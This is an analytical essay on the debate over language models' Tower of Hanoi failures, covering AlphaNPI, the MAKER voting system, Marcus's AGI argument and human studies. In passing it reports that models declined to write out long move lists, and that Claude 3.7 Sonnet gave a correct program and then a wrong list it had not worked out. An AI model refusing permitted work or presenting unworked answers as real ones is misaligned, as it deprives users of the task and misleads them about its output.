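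After training on two disks, AlphaNPI often learns to take the following eight actions. The middle columns show which peg has each role after each action.

| | Action | Source | Auxiliary | Target | Effect on the disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap auxiliary and target | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| 2 | Solve the tower | 0 | 2 | 1 | Smaller disks go from peg 0 to peg 1 |
| 3 | Swap auxiliary and target | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
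| 4 | Move a disk | 0 | 1 | 2 | Largest disk goes from peg 0 to peg 2 |
| 5 | Swap source and auxiliary | 1 | 0 | 2 | |
| 6 | Solve the tower | 1 | 0 | 2 | Smaller disks go from peg 1 to peg 2 |
| 7 | Swap source and auxiliary | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| 8 | Stop | 0 | 1 | 2 | |

This is the five-line recursive program, with role swaps in place of the peg names that the program passes to each call.

Training took about two hours on a laptop. Pierrot and colleagues tested one trained agent on 2, 5, 10 and 12 disks, and it solved all four sizes, with or without search.

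Their proof extends the two-disk case to taller towers. Before the first action, the five values are the same for every tower of two or more disks, so the network's first action is also the same. After the inner call, assuming it correctly moves the smaller disks, the five values again match those for two disks. The same holds at every step, so the network takes the same eight actions as for two disks. If it solves one disk, and solves two disks with these actions, it solves any number.

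The proof also explains why errors do not accumulate. If the agent solves a single disk with two actions, move and stop, then A(n), the number of actions for n disks, satisfies

A(n) = 2A(n − 1) + 8, with A(1) = 2,

which gives 20,472 actions for twelve disks. But these are repetitions of only ten different decisions, eight for a larger tower and two for a single disk. The agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, so if those ten decisions are right, so are all 20,472. A language model that writes a list of moves has a different text in front of it before every move, so getting one move right does not guarantee the next.

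The network had to learn very little, because the designers built the recursion into the puzzle. When the program calls itself, the simulator removes the largest disk and treats the current roles of the pegs as the starting roles. When the call ends, it puts the disk back. If the larger disks weren't removed, they would affect the network's inputs. For example, once disk 1 had left the source peg, disk 2 would be free to move, and the inputs would differ from those in a one-disk puzzle.

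Pierrot and colleagues also lowered the reward for non-recursive solutions, since a search on two disks can easily find the three moves without recursion. They chose the recursive method over the iterative rule because the latter depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even, which they expected to be very hard for a network to learn.

The proof does not cover every trained agent, because some may solve two disks in another way. AlphaNPI's results on sorting were weaker. After training on short lists, the recursive version sorted all the test lists of 100 numbers when it could search before each action, but only 10 percent without search. So recursion limits the number of decisions a network has to get right, but the network can still get some of them wrong.

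More recent work on the puzzle still uses the classical algorithm. For example, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) generates the solutions in its dataset with the recursive program.

### Language models that write the program

A language model can also write a program that prints the moves instead of listing them itself. Lawsen asked for this in the 15-disk test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The full solution has 32,767 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, writing it out would take about 328,000 tokens, or five times the limit in the Apple tests.

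The program is short. If it took 150 tokens and a model got each token right 99.99 percent of the time, the whole program would be right 98.5 percent of the time, while a 328,000-token list of moves would almost never be right. Once the program is right, the computer that runs it keeps track of the stack and makes no mistakes, so 15 disks are no harder than three.

Lawsen takes the result as evidence that the models' reasoning is intact. Shojaee and colleagues reply in their November revision that letting the models use tools such as a code interpreter would reveal nothing about their understanding, because the training data probably includes the program. A model that had memorised the five-line program would pass Lawsen's test without understanding the puzzle.

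They cite the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. They also compare the models to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software gives the answer instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools make AI systems more useful, and see a use for them when a model has to work out code that is not already known.

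The memorisation point is good, and Lawsen's test does not address it. The exam analogy is weaker, because listing 1,023 moves mostly tests whether a student can repeat a simple rule without slipping. A student who wrote a correct general method for integration would show more understanding than one who did a thousand routine integrals.

Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could write complex code. But writing a program and executing it step by step are different tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was in both studies, could write a recursive program for the puzzle but failed on tall towers even with one in its prompt.

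The Decoder quotes another objection from Lawrence Chan, who asks why anyone should judge a language model without its tools when even chatbots like ChatGPT come with a code interpreter and internet access. Chan is right if the question is what the whole system can do, and the Tower of Hanoi is easy for that system. But Shojaee and colleagues are asking what the network can do by itself.

Changing the rules would help distinguish memory from understanding. For example, disk 1 might be allowed to move only clockwise, from peg 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 0. The standard program still works with 14 disks, because disk 1 always moves clockwise when the number of disks is even. With 15 disks, the program's first move takes disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2, which breaks the new rule.

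To fix this, the program has to replace every anticlockwise move of disk 1 with two clockwise ones, which are always legal because the smallest disk can rest on any other. This brings the total for 15 disks to 49,151 moves. A model that could only reproduce the standard program would pass with 14 disks and fail with 15.

### One move per call

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, researchers from the Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin agree that a program could solve the puzzle. They use it to test how many steps a system of language model calls can carry out without a mistake. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate set of calls for every move.

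The prompt for each call contains the rules, the solution for three disks, the previous move, the current position of all 20 disks and a strategy (the iterative rule, with disk 1 always moving clockwise). The model has to reply with the next move and the resulting position. A program copies both into the next prompt, so no call has to process the text of earlier calls.

Because the direction is fixed, the strategy works for 20 disks but would build a tower of 19 or 21 on the wrong peg. Disk 1 moves anticlockwise in the three-disk solution in the same prompt, which contradicts the strategy. The researchers say that models usually suggest this strategy when the prompt doesn't include one. They supplied it to test execution separately from what they call insight.

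Before the full run, they measured how often various models got a single move wrong. The rule determines the correct position before every move, so they could test moves picked at random from anywhere in the solution. The error rate hardly changed as they added disks. That makes sense, since an extra disk adds only one number to the position that the model has to read and copy.

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors, but the researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a cheaper non-reasoning model that made about one error per 1,000 moves. That error rate is far too high for a million moves, so they added voting.

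### How the voting works

For each move, the system collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

Let p be the probability that a call gives the right answer, and suppose that all wrong answers are the same. Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image, in which right and wrong votes change places and the wrong answer wins. The winning sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio doesn't depend on how long the vote lasts, so it gives the odds that the right answer wins. The probability is therefore

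1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The probability that all s moves are right is this number to the power s. For 20 disks and p = 0.999, the formula gives these results.

| Lead needed (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves in the solution | Chance of a perfect solution | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,049 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | about 1 in 1 million | about 1 | 35% | 2.0 |
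| 3 | about 1 in 1 billion | about 0.001 | 99.9% | 3.0 |

Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong move about 1,000 times less likely but adds only one call per move. The researchers wanted at least a 95 percent chance of success, so they set the required lead, k, to 3. A model that was right only 90 percent of the time would need a lead of 8.

The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, s. For Lucas's 64 disks, a lead of 7 would be enough at p = 0.999, but the system would need more than 10^20 calls. The number of calls is proportional to s × ln s, so each extra disk slightly more than doubles it.

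Voting needs short answers that can match exactly. If each call wrote m moves, all m would have to be right for the vote to count, which happens with probability p^m. The researchers' formula for the cost per move is approximately

ck / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of writing one move once. The next table applies it to 20 disks with p = 0.999 and a 95 percent chance of success.

| Moves per call (m) | Lead needed (k) | Cost per move, as a multiple of c |
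|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 2 | about 44,000 |

Very long answers are unworkable, but at this error rate the formula makes 100 moves per call slightly cheaper than one, so it does not by itself show that one move per call is best. The formula is probably too optimistic about 100-move answers. It assumes that a model is as accurate on the hundredth move of an answer as on the first, and that each call has only one possible wrong answer. The researchers note that the second assumption favours long answers. In practice, there would be many ways to get 100 moves wrong.

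### Repeated mistakes and discarded answers

The formula also assumes errors are independent. If a model misreads a position the same way every time, more votes only repeat the mistake. If errors were independent, with an error rate of one in 1,000, the first two votes should both be wrong on about one move in the whole solution. The researchers found many more such moves when they accepted long or badly formatted answers.

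They therefore discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 percent of the time. In one, for move 539,011, the model listed disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. As a result, it found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and went over the same options until it reached 2,048 tokens. The format check also rejected any position that did not include all 20 disks exactly once, but did not test whether a move was legal.

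Discarding answers requires extra calls but can still save money. Suppose discarding 5 percent of the answers raised p from 0.99 to 0.999. The lead needed would fall from 4 to 3, and the average number of calls per move would fall from about 4.1 to 3.2.

In the full run, most moves needed only three votes. The hardest, step 10,241, needed 18. Disk 1 had just moved, and the correct move was to take disk 2 from the top of peg 2 to peg 1. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some answers the model mistook disk 14, the first disk listed for peg 2, for the top one. It then moved disk 13 onto disk 14, although ten smaller disks were in the way.

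Some of these wrong answers added disk 13 at the start of the list for peg 2, and others added it at the end. They counted as different answers, which split the wrong votes, and the right answer eventually won.

A simple program that checked the rules would have rejected both wrong answers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) similarly describes MAKER's voting as random redundancy, not a deterministic check. But a legality check would not catch every mistake, because moving disk 1 in the wrong direction is legal. Catching that mistake would require programming the strategy into the checker, which could then solve the puzzle by itself. Voting also works on tasks for which nobody has such a program, as long as the right answer is the most common one.

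*Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) also tests a system of language models on the puzzle, but by an easier standard. It accepts any legal route to the goal, even one with detours.

The million-move run used far more computation than the five-line program, which solves the same puzzle in a few seconds. The run took at least 3.1 million model calls. The shortest answer in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, and if that is typical of the shortest answers in later rounds, the run produced at least 800 million tokens.

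The run shows that a small model can follow a simple rule for a million steps if each call reads only a short text and voting corrects its errors, but the prompt supplied the rule, so the run does not show that the system can find it. The researchers have begun to test that ability with multiplication. In a preliminary version, some calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and the rest solve the pieces. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers.

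## Do the failures show a limit on reasoning?

A small language model can follow a rule for a million moves if a program gives it one position at a time and voting removes its errors. The models in the Apple tests had no such help and failed at about eight disks. Marcus concluded from these failures that models of their kind will probably never reach AGI, which is a stronger claim than Shojaee and colleagues made.

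### Marcus's argument and the Apple claim

The argument that Marcus published in June 2025 has three premises:

1. Claude and o3 fail on a puzzle that an AI program solved in 1957 and that first-semester students solve routinely.
2. They fail because they have not learned a general procedure, only something that works on small cases.
3. Systems that do not learn general procedures are unlikely to reach AGI.

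Only the first appears in the post in this form. The second comes from Marcus's warning that a model that can handle four disks may "seduce" people into thinking it has built a general solution. The third comes from his view that AGI would combine human adaptiveness with the reliability of a computer.

Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the Apple study, wrote to Marcus that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent". The main evidence was a test in which putting the recursive program in the prompt did not improve the models' results, and Mirzadeh also drew on the models' written thinking. Mirzadeh added that the researchers were not claiming that models lack intelligence because they have limits and people have none.

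The paper makes no forecast about AGI. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models of 2025 fail to develop generalisable reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity, and that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers. They acknowledge that their puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning, and that they could not inspect the networks because they mostly used the models through the companies' interfaces. That lack of access makes Mirzadeh's remark about the models' process hard to support, because the text a model writes is not a full record of how it reaches an answer.

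### Finding a method, stating it and carrying it out

The word "reasoning" covers three abilities in this debate: finding a method for a problem, stating the method, and carrying out many steps of it without error. A system can have some of these abilities without the others, as the table shows for the eight-disk tower.

| | Finds the method | States the method | Writes 255 correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|
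| Five-line program on a computer | No, a programmer did | The code is the statement | Yes |
| Student who learned the recursion in class | No, a teacher explained it | Yes | Perhaps, with patience |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 | Unknown, since it had probably seen the solution in training | Yes, as a program | Almost never |

The Apple task mainly tests execution. A model needs some method to succeed, but a wrong list of moves does not show whether the method or the execution was wrong. When the prompt contains the program, the task tests only execution.

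Shojaee and colleagues find it especially striking that models fail even when given the algorithm, because devising a solution should take far more computation than following one. That is true when the solver has to search for the solution. But a language model that already knows the Tower of Hanoi can recall a program of perhaps 150 tokens, while writing out the moves for ten disks takes about 8,000, so following the method takes longer than recalling it.

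River Crossing is a better test of finding a method than the Tower of Hanoi, and Claude did badly on it. Lawrence Chan, the METR researcher who defended the models' refusal to write out long lists, notes that the Tower of Hanoi needs only a fixed rule, while River Crossing requires a search among many possible crossings. But he also noticed that models seemed to do much better on River Crossing when the prompt used a familiar name such as "missionaries and cannibals" instead of the Apple prompt's "actors" and "agents". This supports the Apple researchers' suspicion that some of the models' successes come from memory.

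Lawsen ends the comment by asking whether evaluations can distinguish "reasoning from typing". This contrast understates what execution requires. To write the list of moves, a solver must work out which disk to move next 255 times, and it will fail if it loses track of the disks.

Besides giving a doubtful date, Marcus's first premise therefore compares unlike things. Simon's program carried out a method whose essential parts people had supplied, and nobody credits it with general intelligence. The premise still holds as a claim about carrying out a method, because the models also failed when the researchers gave them one.

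### How people do on the puzzle

Marcus raised one objection to his own argument, that ordinary people have limits much like the ones the Apple team found and that many of them make mistakes with eight disks. He credited it to an anonymous account on X. He gives no figures for eight disks, but the students tested by Fansher and colleagues, none of whom knew the puzzle beforehand, struggled with five. The table shows how many finished within 15 minutes.

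| | Moving disks on a screen | Keeping track mentally |
|---|---|---|
| 4 disks (15 moves) | 100% | 91% |
| 5 disks (31 moves) | 93% | 63% |

The grading was much more lenient than Apple's. When a student broke a rule, the program or the experimenter pointed it out and the student carried on. Students who were working mentally could also ask to see the real position, and on five disks they did so about twice on average. In the Apple tests, one illegal move made the whole answer wrong, and the model had no board to look at. Claude still solved five disks almost every time, but it had probably seen the puzzle before and had no 15-minute limit.

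Nobody could solve eight disks under the students' conditions. Students who worked mentally took about 14 seconds per move on the four-disk tower. At that pace, the 255 moves for eight disks would take about an hour, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks would take about four hours.

People also find some versions of the same puzzle far harder than others. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) describes puzzles with the same positions and moves as the three-disk tower but a different story. In one, three monsters of different sizes hold globes, and the solver has to change the globes' sizes. Each monster stands for a disk, with the largest monster as the smallest disk, and the size of its globe stands for the peg the disk is on. The rule against putting a large disk on a small one becomes a rule against changing a globe to the size of a globe held by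 a larger monster.

People took up to 16 times as long to solve the hardest version in this line of research as the easiest, the original with disks and pegs. Both versions had the same number of positions and the same solution length, so neither can explain the difference. Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute it to working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about. In the monster version, a solver has to imagine the new size of a globe and compare it with another globe while remembering an awkward rule. With disks and pegs, the solver can see most of this.

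Researchers built a computer model with room for about five items in working memory. When it has to hold more than that, it starts to lose items, including its subgoals. Each rule takes up three to five places at first, but only one after practice. The model reproduces a pattern the researchers had seen in people. At first, people move slowly, make some illegal moves, and get no closer to the goal. Once they have learned the rules well enough to plan two moves at a time, they finish quickly with few errors, at about the same speed in every version of the puzzle.

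Someone who gets stuck on the monster puzzle may still be capable of the reasoning it requires. The puzzle has the same structure as the Tower of Hanoi, which most people find easy. If solving one version but not the other showed that a solver had no general method, most people would have none.

Human failures differ from those of the models, however, because people do better when they can see the problem. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who moved the pieces on a screen solved a monster version of the puzzle in half the time that others needed with pencil and paper. When researchers gave language models the current position after every move, the models failed on smaller towers than before and got stuck in loops. Lack of room to hold the position explains much of the human difficulty, but it cannot be the whole explanation for those models.

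Marcus writes that people often fail because they lack memory, and that this should not excuse a language model with gigabytes of it. Most of that memory holds the model's weights, and none of it is set aside for the positions of the disks. But a model can reread every move exactly as it wrote it, which the students could not do, so lack of memory is a weaker explanation for its failures than for theirs.

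### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, how a person uses that knowledge on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt the distinction in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* so that it does not assume a human kind of knowledge. In their version, performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

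Suppose a person who knows the recursion is writing out the eight-disk solution. Move 60 should take disk 3 from peg 1 to peg 2, but the person writes peg 0, where the smaller disks 1 and 2 already are. The Apple simulator would mark the answer wrong. Few people would conclude that the person did not understand the puzzle, because someone who knows the recursion could see the mistake on a real board, explain it and continue from move 59.

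A pocket calculator does long sums perfectly, so it is competent at arithmetic by Millière and Rathkopf's definition, which requires only the capacity to get sums right. But it cannot find a method for a new kind of problem or explain the method it uses. Reliable execution is therefore not enough for reasoning in the wider sense, and the person who slipped at move 60 shows that it is not necessary either.

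Chan saw the third case, a correct program beside a wrong list, when he repeated the Apple test. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that listing the moves would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list in the required format without working it out. If a person did this, we would probably suspect impatience before we suspected that they didn't know how to solve the puzzle. But Claude may instead have memorised the program.

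Millière and Rathkopf call anything that spoils performance without being part of the competence an auxiliary factor. They describe three kinds that affect language models, and each predicts something different about the Tower of Hanoi:

- The task may make an irrelevant demand. If the demand is the long list, models should do well when they write one move at a time. The small model in the million-move run did, with about one error in 1,000 moves, although the prompt told it which rule to use.
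- The model may have too little computation for the problem, in which case more thinking should help. In the Apple tests it helped on puzzles of medium difficulty but not on the hardest, where the ordinary and reasoning versions both failed however many tokens they had.
- Another mechanism in the network may interfere. In an experiment that Millière and Rathkopf cite, a small transformer had already formed a general method for a kind of addition, but memorised answers went on spoiling its results until later training removed them. Something similar could explain why Claude failed earlier on 12 disks than on 10, but nobody has looked for it there.

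The evidence therefore favours competence at applying a given rule to a given position, but is much weaker for anything beyond that. If the ideal conditions include the rule, the board and a vote to correct mistakes, the model's own contribution is quite small. Anyone who defends a model by appeal to competence has to say which obstacle they would remove and show that the model then succeeds, because otherwise the distinction between competence and performance can excuse any failure.

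Critics have to meet a similar standard. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers readily use the distinction to doubt a model's successes but seldom to excuse its failures. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) connects this double standard to what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the distinction can help people avoid both this mistake and the opposite one, seeing human traits in a model too readily.

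### A general procedure or an approximation of one

In his second premise, Marcus infers from the collapse at eight disks that the models have no general procedure. The collapse alone does not show this, because a model with the right procedure and a small, constant error rate per move would also solve five disks reliably and almost never solve ten.

People disputed this kind of inference before the Apple study. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* describes Marcus as arguing that GPT's ridiculous mistakes prove it lacks a specific skill, modelling the world. The post replies that people have no such neat skill either, only messy patterns of thought that come close to the formal ideal when they work well. This is a fair answer about common sense, but it fits the Tower of Hanoi less well, because the ideal procedure is only five lines long and a person can learn it, write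 it down and check each move against it.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, offers a more useful description in a message that Marcus quotes. He says that reasoning models do not reliably learn any single algorithm, but learn to "approximate the unfolding of an algorithm over increasing inference lengths". On this view, a model learns to write text that looks like the record of an algorithm at work, and more training lets it keep this up for longer. Accuracy should then fall as the record grows, and better models should reach taller towers before failing. Solving every smaller tower would not guarantee that a model could solve the next one.

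That matches the results for the 2025 models quite well. It also fits their inconsistency, since a model that imitates the records of several algorithms could start with one and switch to another. But a small random error rate would produce much of the same pattern, so the results do not prove Kambhampati right. He called the problem "not a complete deal killer" for using the models.

Resemblance to a human method does not determine whether a model is competent. Millière and Rathkopf compare a network that has stored a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general algorithm for addition that no person uses. Only the second network is competent, because it can solve new sums. By this standard, Apple's most important finding is that success on small towers did not carry over to large ones, and it matters less whether the thinking looked logical to a reader.

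Marcus had made this complaint before in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, which cited an analysis by Kambhampati's team of OpenAI's o1. The model handled small problems but got worse as they grew. *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* used the same point against critics who expected bigger models to do better. Marcus agreed that they might, but argued that a model that succeeds at six disks and fails by eight gives an "illusion of mastery". Since nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for which task, he wrote, users would have to test everything all the time.

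This is the strongest part of his case. Whether the models fail because they lack a procedure or because they make errors at some rate, a perfect score on small towers is weak evidence of success on large ones. The second premise is only partly established. The models of 2025 did not reliably follow one procedure at every size when they wrote out the moves, but the tests do not show that they lacked the procedure altogether.

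### Does AGI need reliable execution?

The best reply to the third premise is that people have general intelligence without the reliability Marcus asks for. Chan expects to make a mistake if he wrote out 1,023 moves by hand, and says he would write a script instead. He adds that, by the Apple paper's logic, he would lack generalisable reasoning. He thinks that reasoning comes in degrees, that people mostly rely on rules of thumb that worked before, and that what matters is how far those rules apply to new problems.

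Marcus answers that "we have every right to expect machines to do things we can't". People invented computers to do long calculations without mistakes, and he does not want an AGI that forgets to carry the one just because people sometimes do.

This makes the third premise largely a matter of definition. If AGI means a machine with human adaptiveness and a computer's accuracy, a system that cannot follow a known procedure does not qualify. But an occasional slip on a long list would not disqualify a system if AGI means a machine that can match people at most intellectual work. The answer also depends on whether the definition allows the system to use a computer. Marcus counts the models' success with code as support for his position, since he has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic programs. He adds that the models do not yet combine the two reliably or in a general way.

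Willison does not care whether language models lead to AGI. He finds them useful now, whether or not they can solve the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus replied that he still disputes claims that AGI is imminent, even though the models are useful.

Chan also objects that anyone who predicts a limitation will last should explain why more computing power and research will not remove it. Chan's example is GPT-2, which could barely string sentences together in 2019. Marcus's theory that networks break down outside their training data is such an explanation, and its predictions were tested over the next eighteen months.

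### The record of late 2026

In June 2025, Marcus wrote that language models were great on familiar problems and suspect on anything else. He ended by quoting the software engineer Gorgi Kosev, who called them "decent solvers of already solved problems".

This was wrong as a forecast. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved an open mathematical problem, as Quanta Magazine reported. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists later results, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, in the proof checker Lean. No training set contained the answers, because they were not yet known.

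The same kind of system can do well on mathematical proofs and badly on the Tower of Hanoi, even though a proof can be as long as a tower solution. One likely reason is that a model working on a proof can try an idea, find a flaw and discard the attempt, and a proof checker can catch errors the model misses. The Apple task also allowed drafts, but one illegal move among hundreds in the final list made the whole answer wrong, and no checker warned the model before it gave that answer.

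The models remained inconsistent despite their gains in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and asked each of 18 models every question six times. They used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

| | Share correct, top five models |
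|---|---|
| One question, one try | 96% to 98% |
| Four variants, four tries each, all correct | 80.5% to 92.4% |

About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects, which has little to do with the Tower of Hanoi. The questions most like the puzzle ask a model to manipulate symbols by rule or reorder a list. On the group that includes these, again requiring 16 correct answers, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5 percent at high reasoning effort and 55.1 percent at low effort. Gemini's performance on these tasks depended on how much it could write before answering.

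Some of the errors look like the slip at move 60. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made an error in carrying out a simple procedure on text, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different answer. Failure on one question was also a poor predictor of failure on its close variants, which suggests unreliable use of an ability more than a missing one.

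People would not pass this test easily either. A single person was right 90.8 percent of the time on the final set of questions. If mistakes were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about 21 percent of the time. The choice of questions biases the comparison between people and models, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had got wrong and most of their human testers had got right. But people and models do fail on different things, since people were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

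These results show that the forecast did not follow from the failures on the tower. Earlier models failed to write out 255 moves, yet later models of the same broad kind solved problems that nobody had solved before. The results do not show that AGI has arrived, which depends on the definition, or that the newest models can write out a tall tower unaided.

Marcus's warning about reliability still stands. Even the best model in the test sometimes failed a question after answering a nearly identical one correctly, and small error rates compound over a long procedure, as they did in 2025. Marcus also wrote that language models are no substitute for well-specified conventional algorithms. That is still good advice for a job that needs a thousand exact steps, where the sensible use of a language model is to write the program.
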